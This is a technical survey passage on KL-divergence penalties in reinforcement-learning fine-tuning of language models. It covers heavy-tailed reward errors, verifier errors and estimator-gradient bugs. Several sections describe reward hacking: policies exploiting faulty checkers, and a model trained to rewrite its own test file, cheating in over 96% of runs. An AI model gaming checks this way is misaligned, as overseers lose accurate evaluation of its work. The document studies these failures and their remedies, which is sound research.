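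Early stopping helps if the run stops near the peak, but the peak varies by method. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small Qwen model without a KL penalty in the loss. Their proxy agreed with a separate, held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The held-out score peaked at a drift of about 27 nats under PPO and 39 nats under GRPO, so a limit that suited PPO would have stopped GRPO before its peak. At those peaks, the held-out score had risen by 1.20 and 1.27, and the proxy score by 2.35 and 2.80. The two reward models may use different scales, so the size of the gap matters less than the fact that the scores separated as drift grew.

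Some pipelines used a coefficient too small even to stop a run early. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.001. They wrote that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training, because the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, and that it might be unnecessary. At 100 nats the penalty is 0.1, so a gain of 0.1 in the reward model's score offsets it. A difference of that size between two responses means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one only about 52.5% of the time.

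### Very high rewards for very little drift

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that neither a larger coefficient nor a strict KL limit solves the problem when the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kt}$ as $t$ grows. Under these conditions, for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however low, some policy reaches that reward within the limit.

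If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality has a light tail, such a policy is no better than the reference model. This follows from a second theorem, that the average of a light-tailed quantity must approach its value under the reference model as the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

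For an example, let the chance that a response scores above $t$ be $t^{-2}$, for $t$ of at least 1. The average reward is then 2, and one response in a trillion scores above a million. Now take a policy that gives these extreme responses a total probability of 0.1% and scales down everything else evenly. That adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average reward. It actually adds about 2,000, because responses above a million average two million. The KL divergence is

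$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.0207-0.0010=0.0197$$

The proof uses a simpler upper bound, 0.001 × ln(10¹²), which gives 0.028 nats. With the exact figure, the penalty would cancel the gain only if β were above 100,000.

Raising the threshold makes the KL penalty for the exploit even smaller. For gains in average reward of at least 1,000, the table compares this power-law tail with an exponential one, where the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$.

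| Threshold | Probability moved above it | KL with power-law tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10% | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.000027 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from a million to a billion lets the policy use the extreme responses a thousand times less often for the same gain in average reward. Under the power law, the log-ratio for each of these responses rises only from 20.7 to 27.6, so the total KL divergence falls sharply. Under the exponential tail, the log-ratio also rises a thousandfold, from about a million to about a billion, so the KL divergence stays about the same. With an exponential tail and a KL limit of 0.028 nats, no policy could raise the average reward from 1 to more than about 1.26.

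The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. An optimiser that learns from samples would almost never draw a response with a probability of one in a trillion, so it could reach such a policy only by first learning from less extreme responses that it does draw. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together than that the divergence would shrink to zero.

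They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. For the smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, the scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. For the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were also roughly normally distributed, but it was unclear whether the scores of random tokens were heavy-tailed.

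A search for token sequences that Starling overrates found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence from the chat model. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a divergence of 13.35 nats because the chat model would almost never write that sequence. A policy with the same divergence could instead keep only the best one in about 630,000 of the chat model's responses. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out others that are easier to exploit.

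### Errors without heavy tails

When the reward error has a light tail, a policy can't exploit it with almost no KL divergence, but it can still exploit it by moving further from the reference model. Suppose that the reward is true quality plus an error, and that under the reference model the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, up to normalisation. This factor splits into one for quality and one for error, so the average of each rises by $1/\beta$. At β = 0.1, both averages rise by 10 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 100 nats. Half of the gain in reward is error, but average quality never falls as the penalty is weakened.

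Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality rises without limit as β approaches zero. This conflicts with the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who observed the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent in real reward models, but they say the reward models in the earlier experiments may also have had heavy tails.

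They give an example of how dependence between error and quality can cause problems even when the errors have light tails. A reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but makes large random errors on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Optimizing a policy for ever higher scores therefore leads to responses at most one standard deviation better than average.

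A limit on drift does guarantee something in such cases. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality that holds for the reward's error $h$ and any $\lambda>0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

If the error is normal under the reference model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best choice of $\lambda$ limits the average error to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is 1 standard deviation at half a nat and 7.3 at 27 nats, where the PPO run above peaked, which is too high to be very reassuring. If the error has a heavy upper tail, the last term is infinite and the inequality sets no limit on the average error.

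### A reference model that only imitates

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raised a different problem, with the reference model. A KL limit would be a strong safeguard if the reference were a trusted person's actual behaviour, because any policy that has some chance of doing something the person would never do has an infinite KL divergence from that person. But the reference in language-model training is a predictor fitted to what people wrote, and it gives some probability to behaviour that no one has ever shown.

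Cohen, Hutter and colleagues analysed an ideal Bayesian predictor that averages over many hypotheses about the person. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million weight to the hypothesis that, after some unprecedented event, the person will do one simple thing forever. The predictor's probability for any text is then at least a millionth of the probability under that hypothesis. A policy that follows the hypothesis exactly therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, no matter how long it continues.

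Evidence from before the event cannot count against the hypothesis, because until then the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth. The framework also gives more weight to behaviour with a short description, so simple ways of earning reward incur only a small KL penalty even if the person would reject them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the effect could matter in practice, although they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. To fix this, they proposed a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it.

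Real language models are at best roughly Bayesian, so the exact numbers do not apply to them. But the argument still points to a weakness that better reward models would not remove. The KL penalty measures distance from a model's predictions about people, and those predictions are least reliable in new situations.

### Rewards from a program

A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 has an upper limit, so no rare response can earn a fortune. It can still be wrong. A program that runs code against a set of tests will accept code that passes those tests and fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call an accepted but incorrect response a hack. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

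They worked out what a KL penalty guarantees for a policy that starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient. The total objective never falls along the way, so the penalty can never exceed the gain in pass rate. The KL divergence is therefore at most that gain divided by β. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a limit on the probability of a hack:

$$|p_{\text{hack}}-p_{\text{hack, ref}}|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

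A drift of 0.02 nats can change the probability of a hack by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which doesn't rule out any change. For a reference model with a 10% pass rate and β = 0.04, drift is guaranteed only to be at most 0.9/0.04 = 22.5 nats. Even to guarantee a drift of at most 2 nats, β would have to be 0.45, more than ten times *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient.

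The inequality also limits decreases in hacking as much as increases. The penalty depends only on the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so it doesn't favour correct answers over hacks. Moya and colleagues built a proof on this by imagining two worlds with the same prompts, checker and random numbers. Every accepted response that is correct in one world is a hack in the other. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so training makes the same updates and produces the same policy. An update that makes hacks rarer in one world must therefore make correct answers rarer in the other. This means that no method that uses only the checker's verdicts, with or without a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks and no fewer correct answers in every case. Extra information about which responses are correct would distinguish the two worlds.

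The optimal policy doesn't favor honest solutions over hacks either. Both earn the same reward on a given prompt, so the ratio between them stays the same as under the reference model. For example, if the reference model solves a prompt honestly 10% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, the optimal policy at a small β gives about 91% honest solutions and 9% hacks. Hacks are still one in eleven accepted responses, but they are nine times as common overall. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this constant ratio as a baseline for measuring real training.

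Hacking is much more common on prompts that the model can hardly ever solve. If an honest solution has a probability of one in a million and a hack one in a thousand, the optimal policy hacks 99.9% of the time. When we pool results from many prompts, these prompts raise the share of hacks among all accepted responses, even though the odds for each prompt stay fixed. In Li and colleagues' test environment, this effect alone would add 5.7 percentage points to that share.

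### Why training moves away from the reference odds

Training does not usually reach the optimal policy, and the path it takes can change the ratio of hacks to correct answers. This is partly because ordinary gradient steps favour whichever rewarded response is already more common. If hacks start out more common than correct answers, training can therefore widen the gap.

Another reason is that one set of weights produces the responses to every prompt. Suppose that the same wrong answer is accepted on some prompts and rejected on others. With a pass rate of $V$, its advantage before any division by the standard deviation is $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ where the checker rejects it. If a fraction $u$ of the prompts accept it and the model produces it equally often on all of them, the average push is

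$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

Training lowers the probability of a wrong answer that is rewarded on a quarter of prompts when the pass rate is above 25%, and raises the probability of one that is rewarded on every prompt until the pass rate reaches 100%. Li and colleagues derive a more general formula that weights each prompt by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and by how strongly an update on one prompt affects another. They found that other effects of shared weights were about as large, so the formula indicates the direction of the change but does not predict the final result.

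They tested the idea on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of all 100 possible answers exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so its error rate stayed constant while the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer ranged from one to 64. Before reinforcement learning, these wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses, averaged over problems, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty would have left that share unchanged.

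Without a penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and rose to 16.0% when one wrong answer worked on all of them. The ten runs behind the 16.0% figure ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. At three times the learning rate, the pattern was much clearer, and the share rose by 60 percentage points when the wrong answer worked on every problem. With sampled GRPO, the change in the share ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 66 across runs. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, hacking was no longer linked to the number of shared wrong answers.

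This may help explain why studies of faulty checkers reach different results. Li and colleagues cite Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who found that errors in up to 20% of verdicts lowered performance by less than one point, as well as several studies in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified hacking. Scattered errors would tend to cancel out across prompts, unlike a trick that works everywhere. No one has measured the relevant quantities in large language models, so this remains a hypothesis.

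Moya and colleagues show that training can move a small language model far from its starting balance of correct answers and hacks. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that made these easy to copy. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks, along with some rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment did not compare KL coefficients, so it does not measure how much a penalty would have helped.

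### Experiments that varied the coefficient

A strong enough penalty pulls training back towards the reference odds, which is not always an improvement. In the multiplication task, Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3 for wrong answers that each earned reward on only one problem. Without the penalty, training had cut the share of hacks by 10.4 percentage points. With it, the share did not change, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. The lower accuracy is consistent with the optimal policy, because at β = 0.3 the odds of passing can rise only 28-fold, which takes a problem with a pass rate of 1% to just 22%.

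*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem with coefficients in the range that reasoning runs use. The model in its experiment had to combine a few integers to reach a target number. It returned a solution file and a copy of the test file, and the reward came from running the returned test on the solution. The model could therefore earn the reward by rewriting the test. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, had learned from another model's demonstrations, 10% of which cheated this way.

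Damani and colleagues trained the model with the KL coefficient β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, using the starting model as the reference. The hacking rate ended above 96% each time because the penalty was too small to offset the reward for cheating. If the starting model cheated at the same rate as the demonstrations, cheating every time would produce a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats, which is a penalty of at least 0.023 at the highest coefficient. A successful cheat gained a reward of 1.

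The optimal policy might also have cheated often in this task, though probably less than the trained one. Honest accuracy began at about 20%. If the starting model also cheated 10% of the time and its honest successes were spread evenly over the problems, a third of the optimal policy's responses would be hacks. If those successes were concentrated on a few easy problems, the share could be around 80%. Rewriting the test works on every problem, so the shared-weights effect would raise the rate further.

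Damani and colleagues argue that the penalty failed because it works token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole response. But the token-level divergences add up to the divergence for the whole response. A simpler explanation is that the reference model could already cheat, so the trained model could come to cheat constantly without drifting far from it. No coefficient would have made the optimal policy favor an honest solution over an equally rewarded hack.

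In a second task, the same coefficients did make a difference. Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write stories, rewarding it for each story that a language model preferred to a human-written one. Without further constraints, training narrowed the model's style, and more than half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A stronger KL penalty kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the gains in reward. Removing the penalty allowed larger gains but made the stories less like human ones. Even with a coefficient of 0.01, the stories were less like human writing than those from the method Damani and colleagues propose.

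The contrast between the tasks suggests that a small KL coefficient can constrain a model when exploiting the reward requires many departures from the reference model. A change of style affects word choices throughout a long story, and the divergences add up. Cheating on the number puzzle depended on a decision that the reference model already made fairly often, so it may have required little divergence. Damani and colleagues did not report the divergences that would test this explanation.

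### Limiting the damage and repairing the reward

By limiting drift from the reference model, the KL penalty protects far better against exploits that the reference model almost never produces than against bad habits it already has. The high-scoring gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote without a penalty is an example of the first kind. The two-outcome formula used for pass rates gives the minimum KL divergence needed to raise the probability of any response, or group of responses, to a given level. If training keeps the total KL divergence for a prompt to 2 nats, a hack that begins with a probability of one in a million can reach at most 18%, while one that begins at 10% can reach 95%.

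A fixed KL coefficient gives less certain protection than a limit on the KL divergence, but it still helps at the optimum when an honest solution is available. If the reference model solves a prompt 10% of the time and hacks it once in a million attempts, and both earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the 100,000 to 1 ratio of solutions to hacks at any positive coefficient β. Without a penalty, a policy that always hacks is as optimal as one that is always correct.

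The argument against relying on the penalty is that every such benefit depends on the reference model. The penalty can preserve that model's balance between honest answers and hacks, but it can't improve it. Improving it requires new information about which responses are correct, which Moya and colleagues obtained in their digit task by auditing accepted responses. They then adjusted each update to make the hacks they had found less likely, and removed any part of the adjustment that would have slowed the rise in the pass rate. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% of the model's answers to test prompts were correct, compared with 2.2% under plain GRPO. When they audited a quarter of accepted responses, 95.2% were correct.

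Repairing the checker can also work, but the number of errors removed is a poor guide to the benefit. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each of 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one unique to each. One repair rejected the shared answer and another rejected the 64 unique ones, so each removed 64 errors. The model's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the first repair than with the second at one learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one.

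Damani and colleagues took their extra information from demonstrations. They trained a discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the policy's accepted responses, and multiplied the reward by its estimated probability that a response was a demonstration. Cheating rose early in training, but as it became much more common in the policy's responses than in the demonstrations, it probably became easy for the discriminator to detect. The hacking rate fell to 1%, and honest accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. These runs also used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which had left hacking above 96% when it was the only safeguard.

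## KL terms that do not apply the force their formula suggests

The calculations so far assume that training follows the exact gradient of the KL penalty. Training software instead estimates the penalty from sampled responses, and several common implementations get the right value for the divergence but the wrong gradient. One of them applies no restraint, whatever the coefficient. GRPO's version restrains the policy but follows the gradient of a different divergence.

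### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence over whole responses requires a sum over every response the policy could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so the software estimates the divergence by averaging over the few responses it has sampled. The exact divergence at a single position can be computed, because it needs only the two models' probabilities for each token in the vocabulary. But storing all of these probabilities takes a lot of memory (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*).

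Most implementations keep only the probabilities of the token that was actually sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared ways to turn these into an estimate. With $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)$ for the sampled token $a$, the two most widely used are

$$\mathrm{K1}=-\log r,\qquad \mathrm{K3}=r-1-\log r$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. K3 is the estimator that *DeepSeekMath* used. It adds $r-1$ to K1, and this addition averages zero over samples from the policy, so both estimators are correct on average. For the sharpened policy from the three-token example, they give these values:

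| Sampled token | Policy | Reference model | $r$ | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.095 |
| "no" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| "maybe" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | −1.386 | 1.614 |
| Average over the policy | | | 1 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

A single K1 value can be negative, although a KL divergence cannot. K3 is never negative, and its standard deviation here is 0.33, compared with 0.55 for K1. The gap is much wider when the two distributions are close. For two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005 nats, Schulman measured standard deviations of 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.4 times for K3. At 0.5 nats, they were 2 times and 1.7 times the true value.

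### Why a good estimate can have a wrong gradient

A change in the policy's weights affects the KL divergence in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. For an estimator $\hat K$, such as K1 or K3, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat K]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla \hat K]}_{\hat K\text{ in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat K\,\nabla\log\pi]}_{\hat K\text{ in the reward}}$$

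The optimiser minimises the loss, and the software computes the loss's gradient by automatic differentiation. The responses are fixed data by then, so the gradient omits the effect of the weights on which responses the policy writes. A KL estimate placed in the loss therefore contributes only the part of the gradient on the left. If the software subtracts the estimate from the reward instead, it treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes responses with a large penalty less likely, which contributes only the part on the right.

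Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, traced the practice of differentiating the KL estimate to open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct, and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. They concluded that such code generally does not enforce the intended KL penalty.

### K1 in the loss has no average effect

When K1 is in the loss, its expected gradient is exactly zero. For one token, the steps are:

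$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla\,\mathrm{K1}]&=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\nabla\big(\log\pi(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)\\
&=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\\
&=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi(a)}\\
&=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=\nabla 1=0
\end{aligned}$$

The reference model drops out in the second line because its weights are frozen. The third line uses the derivative of a logarithm. The last line holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

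For the sharpened policy, the derivative of K1 with respect to the logit of "yes" is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 when the sample is "yes" and −0.80 otherwise. "Yes" comes up 80% of the time, so the average is 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0. Each sample still moves the logit, so the term adds noise, which grows with β. The gradient does not depend on the reference model, so replacing that model with any other would not change training.

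### The other configurations

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradients for both estimators in both positions. For the sharpened policy, its formulas give the following average gradients. The penalty pushes a token's logit down if the number is positive and up if it is negative.

| Configuration | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the KL divergence | +0.214 | −0.134 | −0.079 |
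| K1 in the reward | +0.214 | −0.134 | −0.079 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | +0.300 | −0.150 | −0.150 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.086 | +0.016 | +0.071 |

Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient because the term it leaves out is zero in expectation, as shown above. PPO pipelines traditionally apply the KL penalty this way.

Putting K3 in the reward pushes this policy further from the reference model. "Maybe" gets the largest penalty, 1.614, because the policy's probability for that token differs most from the reference model's. The policy already uses "maybe" less often than the reference model does, and the penalty makes it rarer still. K3 can also push in the right direction, because a token that the reference model almost never uses gets a large penalty if the policy starts using it.

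Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. For "yes", −0.086 + 0.300 = 0.214.

An estimator can also have the wrong value but the right gradient. K2, another estimator Schulman described, is half the square of the log-ratio. Its average for the sharpened policy is 0.172, while the true KL is 0.203, but Tang and Munos showed that differentiating K2 gives the correct gradient for a single choice.

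### What GRPO's penalty does instead

With K3 in the loss, the average gradient for each logit is simply the policy's probability minus the reference model's. This is the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. Shah and colleagues call it the forward KL and the usual penalty the reverse KL, whereas Tang and Munos use "reverse" for this one. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference model, so GRPO's term does pull the policy back. But the pull comes entirely from the $r-1$ that K3 adds to reduce noise. Tang and Munos note that multiplying $r-1$ by any number leaves the average estimate correct and multiplies the pull by the same number. They therefore consider the restraint incidental and the implementation a bug.

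Forward KL discourages newly adopted tokens less strongly than reverse KL does. Suppose that the policy puts half its probability on a token to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million. The true reverse KL gradient pushes that token's logit down by 3.45 per unit of β, while K3 in the loss pushes it down by only 0.5. The KL penalty limited reward exploitation mainly by heavily penalizing such unlikely outputs, and GRPO's version applies about a seventh of that force in this example.

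Forward KL is stronger against dropping anything the reference model produces, including wrong answers. For a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu-R(y)}$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.04, this policy is right 96.4% of the time. Under the intended penalty, all but one response in 8 billion would be correct. At β = 0.001 the figure is 99.9%, so at very small coefficients the difference hardly matters for accuracy.

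These optima apply to responses that consist of one choice. For longer responses, GRPO applies the forward KL at each token, given the text that the policy has written so far. Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

Even a correct token-by-token gradient omits each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. For example, the policy and the reference model may be almost equally likely to open with "Let me write this as a poem", but assign very different probabilities to the lines that follow. The full gradient discourages the opening because it leads to that drift, whereas a token-level gradient corrects only the lines themselves. Putting K1 in the reward accounts for the later drift if the penalties on later tokens count towards the advantage of earlier ones.

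Zhang and Ba think this makes K1 in the reward the worse choice for reasoning models, because responses in such training are long and rewards are reliable. They report that a penalty on whole responses did not help. Their own method keeps a token-level KL term in the loss but corrects its gradient. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, to 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. The method also replaced the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy, so the gain does not show which kind of gradient is better.

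### Experiments with the penalty alone and with a reward

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a policy that chooses among 100 options, with no reward and only the KL divergence to minimise. With K1 in the loss, the divergence grew as noise moved the policy. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL divergence. This fits a result in Schulman's post, that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two distributions are close. With K1 in the loss, the model drifted further for the same reward, whatever the coefficient.

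The versions differed when the policy started far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model, again with no reward. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 in the loss reduced it only a little. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that the choice of version could matter in long runs where the policy drifts far from the reference.

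### On-policy comparisons with larger coefficients

Shah and colleagues tested all four configurations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 7,500 training problems from MATH. Training was on-policy, with five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. The advantage was a response's reward minus the average reward of the other four, without dividing by the standard deviation, so β directly sets the size of the KL penalty relative to a reward of 0 or 1. They used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, which are much larger than those in many reasoning runs.

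| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but Shah and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the values in between. Where Qwen was stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected from a penalty whose average gradient is zero. The instability probably came from noise in the gradient. Because the penalty applied no force on average, these runs are not evidence that a KL penalty does nothing at one coefficient and ruins training at another.

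In both stable configurations, accuracy fell as β rose. At β = 1, this is partly because even the best policy under the intended penalty can raise the odds of a correct answer only 2.7-fold, which would take a reference model from a 50% pass rate to 73%. At β = 0.05, the odds could rise by a factor of almost 500 million, so any loss of accuracy there would have to come from how the penalty affects learning.

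Shah and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the two stable configurations on new mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. (A relative gain of 19% would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%.) For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). The correct gradient therefore did better in all four comparisons, but only the Qwen results support the claim that it helps most outside the training domain.

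In a further test at β = 0.1, Qwen was trained with K3 in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient. It did better than Qwen trained with K3 in the loss alone, and on the science questions it also did better than Qwen trained with K1 in the reward. The two K3 runs differed only in where the estimator was placed, which supports the gradient as the explanation.

The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because the same β does not restrain the policy equally in both cases. On the sharpened policy, the average pull of K3 in the loss is about 1.4 times the true pull. If a weaker penalty gives higher accuracy, as it did in these runs, some of the advantage of K1 in the reward could come from weaker restraint. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal KL divergence, and found little difference, though only at low divergence. A similar comparison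 at high divergence would show how much the gradient itself contributes.

Correcting the gradient also doesn't make a KL penalty beneficial. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a KL penalty did best.

### The missing weight in off-policy training

In off-policy training, the responses come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so tokens appear in the batch more or less often than the current policy, $\pi$, would produce them. The reward part of the objective corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the importance weight $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight.

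Suppose the older policy gave "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the current policy is the sharpened one. "Maybe" then appears in the batch twice as often as it would under the current policy. The average gradient of K3 in the loss becomes +0.453 for "yes", −0.164 for "no" and −0.288 for "maybe", about twice as strong overall as the true gradient. GRPO's penalty can therefore change in strength from one step to the next even if β stays the same.

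Zhang and colleagues' correction is to use $\rho\cdot\mathrm{K3}$ in the loss. This also repairs the gradient that automatic differentiation gets wrong, because $\rho$ itself depends on the current policy:

$$\nabla(\rho\,\mathrm{K3})=\rho\,(\mathrm{K3}+1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi=\rho\,\mathrm{K1}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The gradient of the corrected estimate, averaged over the older policy's samples, now equals the true gradient of the KL divergence at that token. The correction also works in on-policy training, where $\rho$ equals 1. Multiplying by $\rho$ then leaves the estimate's value unchanged, but the derivative of $\rho$ supplies the missing part of the gradient.

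The weight corrects each token's own probability, but not the probability of the text before it, which the older policy also wrote. Correcting for the whole response would mean multiplying the weights of all its tokens, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product becomes very noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens had a weight of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000.

Zhang and colleagues report up to 6 percentage points higher accuracy than DAPO on the AIME mathematics competition. Their method also changed the clipping and updated the reference model during training, so this comparison does not measure the effect of the weight alone.

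DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, used the same correction to train its V3.2 model, released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek, 2025) presents the correction as a way to remove systematic errors and help training converge stably. According to the report, it matters most when the current policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference model does.

Without the correction, K3 multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by $1-r$. For "maybe" under the sharpened policy, the multiplier is −3. If the policy's probability for "maybe" fell to 0.0002, the multiplier would be −999, so a single rare sample could produce a very large update. With the correction in on-policy training, the multipliers in these two cases are K1's values, −1.4 and −6.9.

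*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, finds that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses the uncorrected form. It recommends putting the KL term in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted version.

### Which reports of "no effect" this could explain

If the code used K1 in the loss, the wrong gradient fully explains a report that the KL penalty made no difference, because the experiment in effect compared training without a penalty to the same training with some added noise. Using K3 in the reward could explain the opposite finding, that a KL penalty stops a model from learning.

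The explanation is at best partial for GRPO's usual K3 term in the loss. That term does apply a force, and at low divergence Tang and Munos could not distinguish its results from those of the correct gradient. The explanation could account for the term's failure to stop the policy from adopting outputs that the reference model almost never produces. But if the term made no difference in a run that stayed close to the reference model, a small coefficient is the more likely reason.

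This error does not explain other reports of little or no effect. Bai and colleagues subtracted their penalty from the reward, where K1 gives the correct gradient, but they used a tiny coefficient. The model that Damani and colleagues trained would probably have cheated on number puzzles even with a correct gradient, because the starting model already cheated.

Comparing runs at several values of the coefficient β can reveal the error. The logged KL divergence of a single run is not enough, because K1 and K3 both estimate the divergence correctly wherever the code puts them. If the penalty works, a larger β should leave the policy closer to the reference model, as it did for Gao, Schulman and Hilton. If the final divergence doesn't change even when β is large enough to make the penalty about as large as the reward, the code is probably not applying the intended gradient.

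## How reasoning pipelines dropped, weakened or re-anchored the KL penalty

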